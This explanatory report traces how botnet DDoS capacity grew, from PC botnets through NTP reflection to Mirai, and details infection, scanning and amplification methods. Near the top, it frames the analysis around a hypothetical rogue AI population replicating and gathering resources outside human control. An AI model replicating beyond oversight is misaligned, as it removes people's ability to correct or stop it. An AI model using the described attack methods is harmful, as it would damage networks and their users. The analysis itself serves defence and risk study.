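# Botnet capacity and the growing base of connected devices, from PC botnets to Mirai and Aisuru

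## What a botnet is and how its attack capacity is measured

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by an operator. Each device is called a bot, and its owner usually doesn't know it has been hijacked. Criminals built the first botnets from personal computers and later ones from Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as cameras, video recorders, home routers and TV boxes. They use botnets to send spam, steal data and launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working.

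Police forces, internet providers and security companies have fought botnets since the early 2000s. They have never eradicated them, only suppressed them, which means keeping the threat at a tolerated level through continuing action. Meanwhile, floods of attack traffic have grown. *Bigger and badder*, Salvador's history of attack sizes published by the protection company Cloudflare, starts with a flood of 309 gigabits per second (Gbps, billions of bits per second) in 2013. At the end of 2025, Cloudflare recorded one about a hundred times as large, at 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps, trillions of bits per second), as PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026) reported.

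How much of that growth came from insecure devices becoming more numerous and faster, and how much from the operators' own work? A rogue AI population consists of copies of AI systems that run, obtain resources and replicate outside human control. If people suppressed such a population but did not eliminate it, would better hardware and models increase its capacity in the same way?

### From camera to bot

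Most personal computers in botnets were infected when their users opened an attachment or visited a web page that installed malicious software. A camera has no user who does these things, so the malware has to find the device itself. The best-documented case is Mirai, a 2016 botnet whose source code became public. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its infection cycle from that code in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

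A bot sends probes to random internet addresses, looking for devices that accept Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a machine remotely. When a device answers, the bot tries ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If one works, the bot sends the address and login details to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logs in, identifies the device's processor type and makes the device download the matching version of the malware. The malware deletes its own file, disguises its name in the list of running programs, and shuts down rival malware and the login service it came in through. The device, now a bot itself, starts scanning for further victims and waits for commands.

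Mirai does not survive a reboot, so unplugging an infected camera removes it. But the camera still has its factory password, so the next probe reinfects it. An infection like this sustains itself as long as each infected device infects at least one other before somebody cleans it.

Bots take their orders from a command-and-control (C2) server. Each bot connects to an address written into the malware, the operator tells the server what to attack, how and for how long, and the server relays this to every connected bot. The internet company Akamai ran a program that posed as a Mirai bot and, over five months, logged 64,000 commands from 484 servers. Antonakakis and colleagues reduced these to 15,194 separate attacks.

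The C2 server is also the weak point, because bots that cannot reach it stay infected but idle. Some operators work around this by using a domain name, which they can point at a new server if the old one disappears. Mirai's bots at first contacted a fixed IP address, but its operators switched to a domain name within weeks. Other botnets have no central server, and their bots pass commands to one another.

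### What the operator gets out of it

Sending spam was an early way for botnet operators to make money. Using hijacked computers hides the sender and makes the computers' owners pay for the bandwidth. Srizbi, a botnet of about 400,000 computers, at one time sent more than half of all botnet spam.

Attackers can also hire a botnet through a booter service, where they pay a fee and name a target without controlling the botnet themselves. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024), which compares industry and academic data on DDoS attacks, describes renting as a common way for attackers to get attack capacity. Antonakakis and colleagues thought Mirai's victims, which included Minecraft servers, a Liberian telephone company and a Russian cooking blog, resembled those of a booter service. Aisuru, the botnet behind several recent record attacks, is also for hire, according to The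 Hacker News (2025).

Operators can also rent out the bots' home internet connections as residential proxies. A customer's traffic then passes through somebody's infected TV box and appears to the website to come from an ordinary household. This income makes bots worth keeping even when nobody is ordering attacks. It also gives operators some reason to hold bots back from a flood, since an internet provider that notices the flood may disconnect the device.

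### Bits, packets and requests

Engineers measure a flood in bits, packets or requests per second. *Exponential growth in DDoS attack volumes* (Menscher, 2020), which discusses Google's defences, matches each measure to the resource the flood exhausts. A high bit rate fills network links. If a company's connection carries 10 Gbps and 50 Gbps of junk arrives, most of the real traffic can't get through. A high packet rate overloads the equipment along the way, since a router or firewall must examine every packet, however small. A high request rate exhausts the application server, which has to do some work, such as a database search, for each page requested.

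An attacker can raise one measure while the others stay modest. A 1 Gbps link full of 1,500-byte packets carries about 83,000 of them a second. The same link full of the smallest packets carries more than a million a second, so a flood of small packets may overwhelm a router without filling the link.

According to Cloudflare's threat report on the first half of 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026), 100 Mbps (millions of bits per second) of traffic can overwhelm a server or website. A flood of 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and one above 1 Tbps strains even major internet infrastructure.

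The three measures have grown at different rates. By Salvador's count, the largest floods grew about 20-fold in bits per second between 2013 and 2024, 10-fold in packets per second between 2015 and 2024, and 70-fold in requests per second between 2014 and 2024. Part of the growth in requests came from new technique, which can raise the request rate without better devices. In 2023 attackers began to exploit a flaw in the web protocol HTTP/2 by repeatedly sending requests and immediately cancelling them, and Google received a flood of 398 million requests per second. Bits per second depend more directly on the hardware and the connection, so they are the natural unit for attack capacity, the largest flood a botnet can produce.

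### The capacity formula

In a direct attack, one that the bots send straight to the target, capacity is a product of three terms:

*attack capacity = infected devices × share taking part × usable upload speed per device*

The number of infected devices is itself a product:

*infected devices = vulnerable pool × share captured*

The vulnerable pool is the part of the device base (all devices connected to the internet at a given time) that attackers can currently take over. No operator gets all of it, because rivals compete for the same cameras. After Mirai's code became public, Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of C2 servers that shared no infrastructure with one another.

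Not every bot joins every attack. Some are offline, and the operator may be keeping others for different customers. Mirai gives a rough idea of the share that takes part. Its population was 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, and a flood on September 25 came from about 159,000 addresses, or roughly half to four fifths of the bots. An attack in October came from 107,000 addresses, but a share calculated for it would mean very little, because competing operators had divided the population by then and only 71% of those addresses matched known Mirai bots.

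Attack capacity depends on the bots' upload speed because they attack by sending traffic. The home connection is only one limit on usable speed, since a cheap camera with a weak processor may be unable to use the connection's full upload speed.

In a reflection attack, where bots send small requests in the victim's name to open servers that send larger replies to the victim, the product gains a further term:

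*attack capacity = infected devices × share taking part × usable upload speed per device × amplification factor*

The amplification factor is the size of the reply divided by the size of the request. In an example Rutgers University gives its students, a factor of 50 means the victim receives 50 bits for every bit the attacker sends. For Mirai-type botnets, the factor is nearly always 1. Only 2.8% of Mirai's attack commands used amplification, compared with 74% for booter services.

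Suppose a million cameras have a guessable password and one operator captures a fifth of them. If half of those 200,000 bots join an attack and each sends 5 Mbps, the flood is 500 Gbps. Some years later, shops have sold another million of the same camera, and the typical bot can send 20 Mbps. Using the same methods, the operator again captures a fifth of the cameras and uses half of those in an attack, which now produces a 4 Tbps flood.

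### Passive growth

That eightfold rise is passive growth, which is a rise in capacity caused by a better environment, without added effort or skill from the population or its operators. Each term in the formula can change because of the environment or because of added effort or skill.

| Term | Rises without the operator's doing when | Rises through the operator's work when |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable pool | more insecure devices come online | the operator finds a new way in |
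| Share captured | a rival botnet collapses and frees its devices | the malware scans faster or locks rivals out |
| Share taking part | devices stay connected for more of the day | the operator commits more bots to one target |
| Usable upload speed | homes get faster lines and makers fit faster chips | the operator seeks out better-connected machines |
| Amplification factor | new open servers with large replies appear | the operator finds a protocol with larger replies |

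The number of vulnerable devices and their upload speed have the most room to grow, because the two shares cannot exceed 100%. Millions of households and manufacturers also increase the device count and upload speed for reasons unrelated to botnets.

The word "added" matters in the definition because Mirai's bots never stop scanning, and without that scanning the botnet would disappear as owners rebooted their devices. Growth still counts as passive if the same code, run with the same effort, captures more or faster devices than it did a year earlier.

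Some cases are hard to classify as either passive growth or the operator's work. In late November 2016 a Mirai variant began to exploit a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers, and the number of infections jumped to a peak of 600,000. The routers were already online and the operator found a way into them, so by the definition the jump was not passive. But the same work would have yielded little if providers had not installed so many routers with that flaw. Because the terms multiply, the credit is best divided by factors. In the camera example, the pool contributed a factor of 2 and upload speed a factor of 4, but there is no good way to divide the extra 3.5 Tbps between them.

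Menscher points out that the internet's growth also gives defenders more bandwidth and computing power, and considers the rise in attack sizes less worrying as a result, though still a problem. Cloudflare put its network capacity at 500 Tbps in 2026, about sixteen times the record flood, but that does not help a small website without the protection of such a network.

### Why the figures are uncertain

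A record attack is the largest one made public, which may not be the largest that occurred. Google absorbed a 2.5 Tbps flood in September 2017 but didn't disclose it until October 2020. Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks* lists smaller attacks published between those dates, including 1.3 Tbps against the software site GitHub in 2018 and 2.3 Tbps against an unnamed Amazon customer in 2020. Similarly, Mirai's 623 Gbps attack in 2016 was smaller than an 800 Gbps flood reported that year against an unnamed target. Even the largest attack a botnet has launched shows only its minimum capacity, because the operator may have been able to send more traffic.

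The companies that publish attack reports also sell protection. Hiesgen and colleagues reviewed 24 industry reports from 22 vendors and found that even the most detailed did not clearly explain how the vendor identified an attack, and that some selected numbers that made the threat look worse. They then compared ten data sets for 2019 to 2023. Four of five observers of direct attacks saw them become more frequent, while Akamai saw a slight decline.

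Attack counts are even less reliable. For the first half of 2026, the monitoring company Netscout recorded more than 9.1 million attacks worldwide (Gibson, 2026, *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*), while Cloudflare counted 23.2 million on its network alone. Part of the reason, Salvador concedes, is that nobody can say precisely where one attack ends and the next begins.

Congestion may shrink a flood before anyone measures it. If the bots in one city can send 40 Gbps and their provider has 10 Gbps to spare on its outgoing links, the other 30 Gbps never leaves the city. A victim with a 10 Gbps connection can measure no more than 10 Gbps. The multi-terabit records come from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare because their networks are large enough to receive the whole flood, and some of the growth in published records may reflect the growth of those networks. Observers in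 the middle of the internet may miss part of the traffic because it travels by routes they do not watch.

Counting bots is harder than measuring floods because researchers usually see internet (IP) addresses, which providers keep reassigning. A camera that gets a new address every day looks like thirty bots by the end of a month. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's scans come from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, but the botnet never exceeded about 600,000 devices at once. They got the smaller number by counting only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), a study of Mirai's successors, instead takes the largest number of bots active at one moment within each provider's network and adds these peaks together.

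Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of infected machines, because several machines in a home or office often share one address. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch clearing house for infection reports, uses daily averages because address reassignment starts to distort the count after about 24 hours. Böck, Levin and colleagues warn in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* that raw address counts can drastically overestimate the number of bots. Cloudflare (2025) put Aisuru at one to four million infected devices, so any calculation of its traffic per bot is uncertain by at least a factor of four.

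## PC botnets and reflection attacks, 2000 to 2015

Until 2015 most large botnets consisted of Windows PCs. The largest reported flood grew from 0.4 Gbps in 2001 to 500 Gbps in 2015, but the largest botnets seldom launched such record floods, and their operators mostly used them to send spam and steal passwords. Flood size rose most steeply from 2013 on, largely because of reflection attacks, which need far fewer bots because other people's servers send most of the traffic.

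### Spam and stolen passwords

Storm appeared in January 2007 and spread through email attachments. Its bots passed commands to one another, so there was no single C2 server to shut down. Nobody established its size, and estimates ranged from tens of thousands of computers online at once to 50 million in total.

Srizbi, the spam botnet of about 400,000 computers, began its large mailings the same year. According to *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, a study of the program Srizbi's operators used, the botnet sent up to 80 billion messages a day from at least 260,000 computers, about 60% of the world's spam. That is at most about 300,000 messages per computer per day, or three to four a second. Rival botnets sent far less per machine, and according to the study, the difference came from the design of the operators' program.

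The Mariposa botnet, which security companies discovered in 2009, collected passwords and bank details. Investigators saw its bots at up to 12 million IP addresses, but these represented perhaps 1 million machines. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of PCs, but its operators hardly used it.

The preference for spam and theft makes commercial sense, since a bot that sends spam brings in a little money every day it stays online, while a flood brings in only one fee. Floods were still common. *4th Worldwide Infrastructure Security Report* (McPherson, 2008) surveyed 66 network operators, and spam and DDoS attacks topped its list of botnet uses.

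The largest PC botnets could probably have broken the attack-size records of their time. If each of Srizbi's 400,000 computers could upload 250 kilobits per second, a modest speed for a home connection in 2008, half of them could have sent 50 Gbps. The largest flood reported that year was 40 Gbps. The records of this period are therefore a poor guide to what botnets could do. Capacity also depended on upload speed. Mirai in 2016 had fewer devices than Conficker or Mariposa but produced floods of several hundred gigabits per second.

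### The yearly records

The longest series of data on record floods comes from Arbor Networks, which sold protection against them. From 2005, it asked network operators each year about the largest attack they had seen.

| Year | Largest flood reported | Operators answering |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.4 Gbps | before the surveys |
| 2004 | 8 Gbps | |
| 2006 | 17 Gbps | |
| 2007 | 24 Gbps | |
| 2008 | 40 Gbps | 66 |
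| 2009 | 49 Gbps | |
| 2010 | 100 Gbps | 111 |
| 2011 | 63.5 Gbps | |
| 2013 | 309 Gbps | 220 |
| 2014 | 400 Gbps | 287 |
| 2015 | 500 Gbps | 354 |

The figure for 2001 is for an attack on Yahoo and Amazon. Dark Reading's *Gigabit-speed sustained attacks on the rise* compared it with the 17 and 24 Gbps reported in the 2006 and 2007 surveys. SC Media reported that the 40 Gbps attack of 2008 was connected to a fraudulent investment scheme. According to Anstee's *DDoS Attack Trends Through 2010* (2011), the 100 Gbps recorded in 2010 was a 102% increase in one year. The figure fell to 63.5 Gbps in 2011, but Global Security Mag saw no reason to relax, since a few tens of gigabits per second were already enough to take a business offline.

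These figures are the largest attack sizes reported by a changing group of volunteers. The number of operators answering rose more than fivefold between 2008 and 2015, and a larger group is more likely to include whoever received the worst attack. The surveys could also miss large attacks. Arbor's Danny McPherson, asked on a mailing list about the 2009 figure of 49 Gbps, mentioned evidence of an attack of about 82 Gbps that no respondent had reported (McPherson (2010), in *2009 Worldwide Infrastructure Security Report available for download*).

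The largest DDoS attacks grew slightly faster than internet traffic between 2004 and 2014. TechCentral.ie's *DDoS attack size up 50-fold over past decade* reports that the largest attack grew from 8 Gbps to 400 Gbps, while total internet traffic, by Cisco's figures, grew 42-fold, from 570 Gbps to 24,000 Gbps. The largest attack therefore equalled 1.4% of all traffic in 2004 and 1.7% in 2014. Gary Sockrider, who wrote that year's survey for Arbor, thought the internet's growth helped attackers because it let botnets get larger.

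The record floods grew unevenly, which doesn't look like passive growth even though the end points match. Internet traffic grew fairly steadily, while the record doubled in 2010, stayed at or below about 100 Gbps for three years, then tripled in 2013. Nothing in the world's stock of PCs or home connections tripled that year. Passive growth is also a poor fit for 2001 to 2008, when the record rose 100-fold and McPherson found that attack sizes were growing much faster than link speeds.

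### Cutting off the control servers

McColo, a web hosting company in California, housed control servers for several spam botnets, including Srizbi, the subject of *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009). Together these botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). On November 11, 2008, after a journalist asked about McColo's customers, its internet providers cut it off.

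Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60% after the McColo shutdown. Others reported falls of between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from places that counted only the spam left after blocklists had removed most of it. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge examined the incoming mail of a medium-sized internet provider and found that some recipients noticed a much smaller drop than others. Some filtering methods also worked less well after the shutdown (Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009)).

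Nobody had cleaned the infected PCs, however. When McColo got a connection through another provider for a few hours, its bots started sending spam again. Two weeks after the shutdown, the Asprox and Rustock botnets were back with new control servers. Cutwail had never gone offline, and by then its operators had raised its output (eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*). Mega-D was back by early December (Marshal8e6's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown*, 2008).

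Srizbi's fate is less clear. An expert quoted by eWeek considered it completely defunct, but Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reported its return at the end of November. In February 2009 Microsoft added it to the removal tool that Windows downloads with its updates. Total spam was back at its old level by the second half of March, four months after the shutdown.

In the capacity formula, the shutdown pushed the share of infected devices taking part towards zero but left the number of infected devices unchanged. The operators needed a new hosting contract and some effort to reconnect the bots, which was much less work than infecting several hundred thousand PCs again.

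Later takedowns tried to stop operators from regaining control that way. In December 2009 a group of security companies, working with Spanish police, took control of the domains that Mariposa's bots contacted. The main operator regained control of some bots and used them to flood Defence Intelligence, a Canadian company in the group. Spanish police arrested three people early in 2010. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a US court order, which marshals used to seize Rustock's control servers from several hosting companies. Microsoft also blocked the domain names the bots would have tried next. Rustock, which had about a million bots, did not come back.

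### Conficker after its operators had gone

Conficker was better defended against takedowns. Every day each bot computed a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The operators had to register only one of these to reach their bots, while defenders had to block all 250 every day. Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 to block the domains.

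They mostly succeeded, but in March 2009 two small mistakes let the operators reach part of the botnet and install a new version, which generated 50,000 domain names a day and could also receive updates from other bots. In April some of the bots began to advertise a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. After that the operators abandoned the botnet.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracks what happened to millions of infected PCs that nobody commanded. It uses logs from February 2009 to September 2014 from the Conficker Working Group's sinkhole, servers at the blocked domain names that recorded every bot trying to connect. To limit double counting when PCs were assigned new addresses, the researchers averaged hourly counts of addresses. They left out India, where many customers share an address, and Malaysia, where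 the data had long gaps.

In each of 62 countries they fitted a curve with two parts, one for growth and one for decline:

*bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))* up to the peak

*bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))* after the peak

Here *t* is time in weeks, *K* is the ceiling that the worm approaches as it runs out of PCs to infect, *r* is the growth rate and *t₀* is the midpoint of the growth. *H* is the height of the peak, *t_P* is its date and *γ* is the share of bots lost each week. The fits were close, with R² between 0.95 and 1 in every country.

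Conficker infections in the typical country peaked at the end of 2010, more than a year after the operators had lost control of the worm and long after every patch had become available. The worm kept copying itself without instructions until it had infected most of the PCs it could reach. This wasn't passive growth as defined earlier, because Conficker was spreading through existing PCs and didn't need their number to grow.

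The botnet then shrank at a median weekly rate *γ* of 0.009. That is a loss of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year, which halves the number of bots in about a year and a half. The annual loss was 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. The Working Group counted more than five million infected computers in 2010. At the median rate, five million would have fallen to a little under 900,000 by September 2014, which roughly matches the nearly one million that Asghari and colleagues found.

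Several countries had national centres that collected infection reports, passed them to internet providers and helped customers clean their machines. Germany's centre ran a website with free removal tools and a call centre. Conficker infections did not decline measurably faster in these countries than elsewhere (rank test, p = 0.54), and their growth and peaks showed no clear advantage either. Providers may have ignored Conficker because nobody was using it any more, but that would have been a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses in the logs of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6% when the researchers matched the logs day by day. Two North American providers that had notified customers on their own initiative told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

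### Did Windows hardening shrink the vulnerable pool?

Conficker infections fell even though the number of PCs rose through most of this period, so growth in the device base does not automatically increase attack capacity.

The usual explanation is that Microsoft made Windows harder to take over. In 2003, worms such as Blaster had infected PCs that were simply connected to the internet. With Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, Microsoft turned on a firewall by default to block uninvited connections and urged users to accept automatic updates. The Conficker worm could attack a PC over the internet only if no firewall blocked it and the PC lacked a patch that Microsoft had released in October 2008, a few weeks before the worm appeared. By January 2009, two thirds of machines had the patch. If nobody had installed it, about three times as many machines would have been open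 to this method.

Countries where more people used Windows XP and Vista had more Conficker bots per broadband subscriber at the peak (a correlation of 0.55). Windows 7 was immune. Among XP and Vista users, countries with much unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many bots as countries with little, at the same general level of computer development. Asghari and colleagues suggest that this is because people with pirated copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy. Piracy and computer development together accounted for 78% of the variation in peaks.

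But piracy is correlated with other factors, such as poverty and old computers, and a comparison between countries can't completely separate their effects. The same problem affects connection speed. Conficker's growth rate was slightly lower in countries with faster broadband (a correlation of −0.30), although worms should spread faster over faster connections. The researchers attributed this to wealth, since rich countries have both faster connections and better-maintained PCs. An increase in one term of the formula can therefore come with a decrease in another.

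Other findings weaken the case for hardening. In many countries the Conficker botnet shrank more slowly than Windows XP and Vista use, so people with infected PCs were slower than average to replace them. Some of the decline may have come from people discarding old computers rather than cleaning them. Conficker also had no operator after 2009. An active operator could have installed new malware and looked for new ways to infect PCs, as Conficker's operators did in December 2008, when they updated the worm to spread through USB sticks and weak network passwords. Firewalls don't block either method or stop people from opening attachments. Mariposa and Rustock both reached about a million PCs years after Service Pack 2.

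Conficker's logs also show only how many PCs one worm held. The number that attackers could have taken over by any method was larger, and nobody has a yearly count of it. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that automatic updates and firewalls closed the easiest way into most PCs fast enough to outweigh the growing number of machines, at least for infections that spread by scanning.

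Total attack capacity may not have fallen with the vulnerable pool, because it also depends on upload speeds and on the shares of machines and bandwidth that the operator captures and uses. If the number of PCs doubles while the share that attackers can take over falls from 30% to 10%, the vulnerable pool shrinks by a third. But if upload speeds quadruple in the same years and the operator's shares stay the same, attack capacity still rises 2.7-fold. Hardening could therefore slow passive growth considerably without stopping it.

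Shrinking the pool of vulnerable PCs also depended on Microsoft's unusual control over Windows. The company could reach hundreds of millions of PCs through a single update system, and it kept patching Windows XP for more than twelve years. The pool stayed large where owners had cut themselves off from that system, for example by running pirated copies.

### How a reflection attack works

A botnet with slow connections can still produce a large flood if it gets faster machines to send the traffic. These machines are ordinary servers that answer requests from anybody, and they need not be infected.

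1. The attacker scans the internet for such servers. Popular choices have been Domain Name System (DNS) servers, which translate website names into IP addresses, and Network Time Protocol (NTP) servers, which tell computers the time.
2. Bots, or a few rented machines, send these servers small requests and write the victim's address in the sender field of each packet. The protocols concerned don't check that a request really came from the address it bears.
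3. Each server sends its reply, which is larger than the request, to the victim.
4. The traffic arrives from the servers' addresses, so the victim can't see the bots.

Reflection attacks depend on forging the sender address. A provider can prevent this by discarding outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to its own network, but many never set up such a filter.

NTP servers were useful to attackers because of a diagnostic command named monlist, which returns a list of up to 600 computers that recently contacted the server. In *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla*, Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues (2014) measured how much data servers returned for a single request, which takes up 84 bytes on the network. The median server returned only about four times as much, because its list was short, but a quarter returned at least 15 times as much. Attackers could lengthen the list in advance by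 contacting a server from many addresses.

If 1,000 bots each send 1 Mbps of requests, 1 Gbps in all, the victim receives 4 Gbps through servers with median amplification. An attacker can get far more traffic from the same bots by choosing better servers. Fifty servers at Merit, a Michigan provider for schools and non-profits, had an average amplification factor of 187, and with enough servers like these the victim would receive 187 Gbps. If the attacker used 5,000 of them, each would have to send 37 Mbps, which a server in a data centre could do but most home PCs of 2014 could not. Reflection moves the limit on attack capacity from the bots' upload speed to the number and speed of open servers.

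Some servers sent far more data than their expected maximum. One sent 136 gigabytes after a single request, apparently because a network fault made it process the same packet repeatedly.

### Spamhaus and the time servers

In March 2013 attackers used DNS servers to flood Spamhaus. Threatpost's *High-Volume DDoS Attacks Top Operational Threat to Businesses, Service Providers* identifies this as the 309 Gbps attack that was the largest reported in Arbor's survey for that year. Dark Reading noted that the largest attacks had stayed around 100 Gbps for the previous three years. Arbor's own sensors, which monitored traffic at several hundred networks, measured a peak of 245 Gbps in 2013, nearly two and a half times the 2012 peak (Arbor Networks' *Ninth Annual Worldwide Infrastructure Security Report*).

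NTP reflection came next and grew much faster. In Arbor's data, average worldwide NTP traffic rose from 1.3 Gbps in November 2013 to 352 Gbps in February 2014. Czyz and colleagues, using the same company's data, found that NTP rose from 0.001% of internet traffic to 1%, a larger share than DNS. On February 10, an attack of just under 400 Gbps hit a customer of Cloudflare, which described it in *Technical Details Behind a 400Gbps NTP Amplification DDoS Attack* (2014). In the first quarter of 2014, about 85% of attacks above 100 Gbps used NTP.

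The servers had been there for years. About 1.1 million NTP servers reported when their software was compiled, and 59% of these dates lay before 2012; 13% lay before 2004. What changed was that attackers learned to use them. Czyz and colleagues watched this happen on a large block of unused internet addresses, where any incoming packet is suspicious. Scanning for NTP servers took off in mid-December 2013, and attack traffic rose about a week later. (Roughly half of the increase in scans came from researchers who were looking for the same servers.)

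This 270-fold rise in three months is the period's clearest case of growth that operators caused themselves. Neither the number of servers nor bandwidth jumped between November and February. Some of the growth was passive, because a server with a faster connection sends a larger share of its replies before its line fills up, but that can't explain a rise of this size.

PC botnets probably also had a role in reflection attacks. Czyz and colleagues found that the forged requests came mostly from Windows machines while the scans came mostly from Linux, which fits attackers who scan from their own computers and launch attacks from hijacked PCs. This pattern is only a clue, and it isn't much help in estimating how many bots the attackers needed.

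### Cleaning up the time servers

A volunteer project scanned the whole internet every week for servers that answered the monlist command. The count fell from 1.4 million on January 10, 2014 to 677,000 two weeks later and about 110,000 by late March, a drop of 92% in ten weeks. At its median rate of decline, Conficker would take about five and a half years to shrink by the same proportion.

Security teams and the project's volunteers contacted server operators directly, and the attacks used up bandwidth on the operators' own networks, which gave them their own reason to act. These two things probably made the difference, but Czyz and colleagues couldn't establish how much each contributed. Who managed the machines also seems to have mattered. Professionals fixed theirs sooner, so home computers grew from 17–19% of the vulnerable servers at the start to about a third at the end. North America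 cleaned up 97% of its servers and South America 63%.

The number of open DNS servers, about 34 million, barely fell over a year of similar publicity. Many are home routers, which owners rarely update. Another NTP command, which returns the server's software version, was available on about 4 million servers and amplified traffic about as much as the median monlist server did. The number of servers answering that command fell by only 19%.

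Attackers also used the remaining monlist servers more heavily. The average server sent about ten times as many packets to victims as before, and the number of victims rose from 50,000 in the first weekly sample to 170,000 in mid-March before it fell. By early May, NTP traffic had fallen to a tenth of its peak, but it was still a hundred times its level the previous November.

The clean-up's effect on the size of the largest floods is less clear. One protection company's largest attack in the spring quarter was 59 Gbps, and Help Net Security's *DDoS attack volumes plummet as NTP servers got patched* attributes this low peak to the patching. In the same quarter, Verisign (2014) handled an attack of more than 300 Gbps, its largest ever. Each company sees only attacks on its own customers, so a single large customer can reverse the trend in its figures. Arbor's wider data suggests that large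 attacks kept becoming more common. Its sensors recorded 39 attacks above 100 Gbps in 2013, 159 in 2014 and 223 in 2015 (Ayala (2016), in *Worldwide Infrastructure Security Report*).

Arbor Networks (2015) reported that by early 2015 attackers had also begun using SSDP, a protocol that home devices such as routers and printers use to announce themselves, and that most very large attacks used NTP, SSDP or DNS. The largest reflection attack that Arbor's sensors tracked that year reached 252 Gbps, about half the 2015 record of 500 Gbps, which a survey respondent reported, so the record attack may not have used reflection. Akamai saw more attacks but fewer very large ones at the end of 2015 than a year earlier. It attributed this to booter services, which launched the vast majority of the attacks, relied heavily on reflection and were less able to produce large floods.

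Each patch removed one command from one kind of server. Reflection would have ended if every service provider had filtered out forged sender addresses, but only 44% of those in Ayala's survey did, up from 37% the year before. Providers pay for this filtering themselves, but it protects other providers' customers. Attackers could still send forged requests from networks that didn't filter, and reflection attacks using new protocols set the record again between 2017 and 2020.

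## Mirai in 2016: cameras and routers as a source of attacks

In September 2016 Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers, flooded the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 Gbps of traffic. The bots sent this traffic directly, without the open servers used in many large floods since 2013. Antonakakis and colleagues at universities and companies including Akamai, Google and Cloudflare pooled their data to explain how the botnet had grown. During their study period, from August 1, 2016 to February 28, 2017, Mirai grew from nothing to 600,000 bots, then shrank to about 100,000.

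### Carna and BASHLITE

Mirai had forerunners. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 devices that still had their factory passwords and used this botnet, Carna, to scan the whole internet rather than to attack anyone. BASHLITE, a botnet program for floods, appeared in 2014 and tried six usernames and 14 passwords to log in to devices. After its source code leaked in early 2015, other attackers produced more than a dozen variants, according to a report by the companies Flashpoint and Level 3 quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2016). By the summer of 2016 floods from one BASHLITE botnet had reached 400 Gbps, and press reports put the number of devices infected by all versions at a million.

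Mirai used BASHLITE's method with two improvements. Its list of 62 username and password pairs includes most of BASHLITE's and adds the factory logins of particular cameras, recorders and routers. It also scans faster. Software that tries to connect to many machines normally stores a record of each attempt while it waits for an answer, but a camera has little memory for these records. A Mirai bot instead writes the address it is probing into the packet's sequence number, a field that normally holds a random value. A device that answers returns this number plus one, so the bot can recognise the answer without having stored anything.

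Mirai shuts down rival malware, including a version of BASHLITE. *Mapping Mirai* (2016), on the blog MalwareTech, notes that Mirai also locks owners out of their own devices because it closes the login service.

Mirai bots skip about 340 million IP addresses when they scan. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) lists the owners of some of these addresses, including the US Department of Defense, the US Postal Service and General Electric. Mirai's creators presumably wanted to avoid attention from organisations that would investigate.

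### How the researchers counted the bots

No single source could show the whole botnet, so Antonakakis and colleagues combined several.

| Source of data | What the researchers learned from it |
|---|---|
| 4.7 million unused internet addresses | number and location of bots |
| Censys, a project that regularly scans the whole internet | type and maker of infected devices |
| Decoy devices and an archive of malware | 1,028 versions of Mirai |
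| Records of domain-name lookups | which C2 servers belonged together, and their relative size |
| Akamai's program that posed as a bot | attack commands from September 27 on |
| Logs from Akamai, Google and Dyn | addresses that took part in three attacks |

The count of bots depends on the unused addresses belonging to Merit, the Michigan network provider, because a bot that probes random addresses will hit them regularly. Mirai's probes are also identifiable because their sequence number equals the destination address. An ordinary packet has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching in this way. Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 accidental matches in all their data and found 116.2 billion matches.

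The hourly count of active bots grouped the packets from each address into scans. A scan counted if its estimated rate was at least five packets a second, and it ended after 20 minutes without a packet. Merit's block makes up about one in 840 of the addresses that Mirai probes, so a bot sending five probes a second hits the block about once every three minutes. If no packet arrives for 20 minutes, the bot has almost certainly gone or changed its address. The count leaves out bots that scan more slowly, so it may be somewhat low.

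Estimates of the botnet's size depended heavily on the counting method. In the same weeks, MalwareTech ran about 500 decoy devices, logged 72,000 addresses in 12 hours and estimated that a full day would yield 120,000, well under half of what Antonakakis and colleagues found at the botnet's September peak. The decoys mostly recorded the fastest bots, because a bot sending five probes a second would need 18 days on average to hit one of the 500 addresses.

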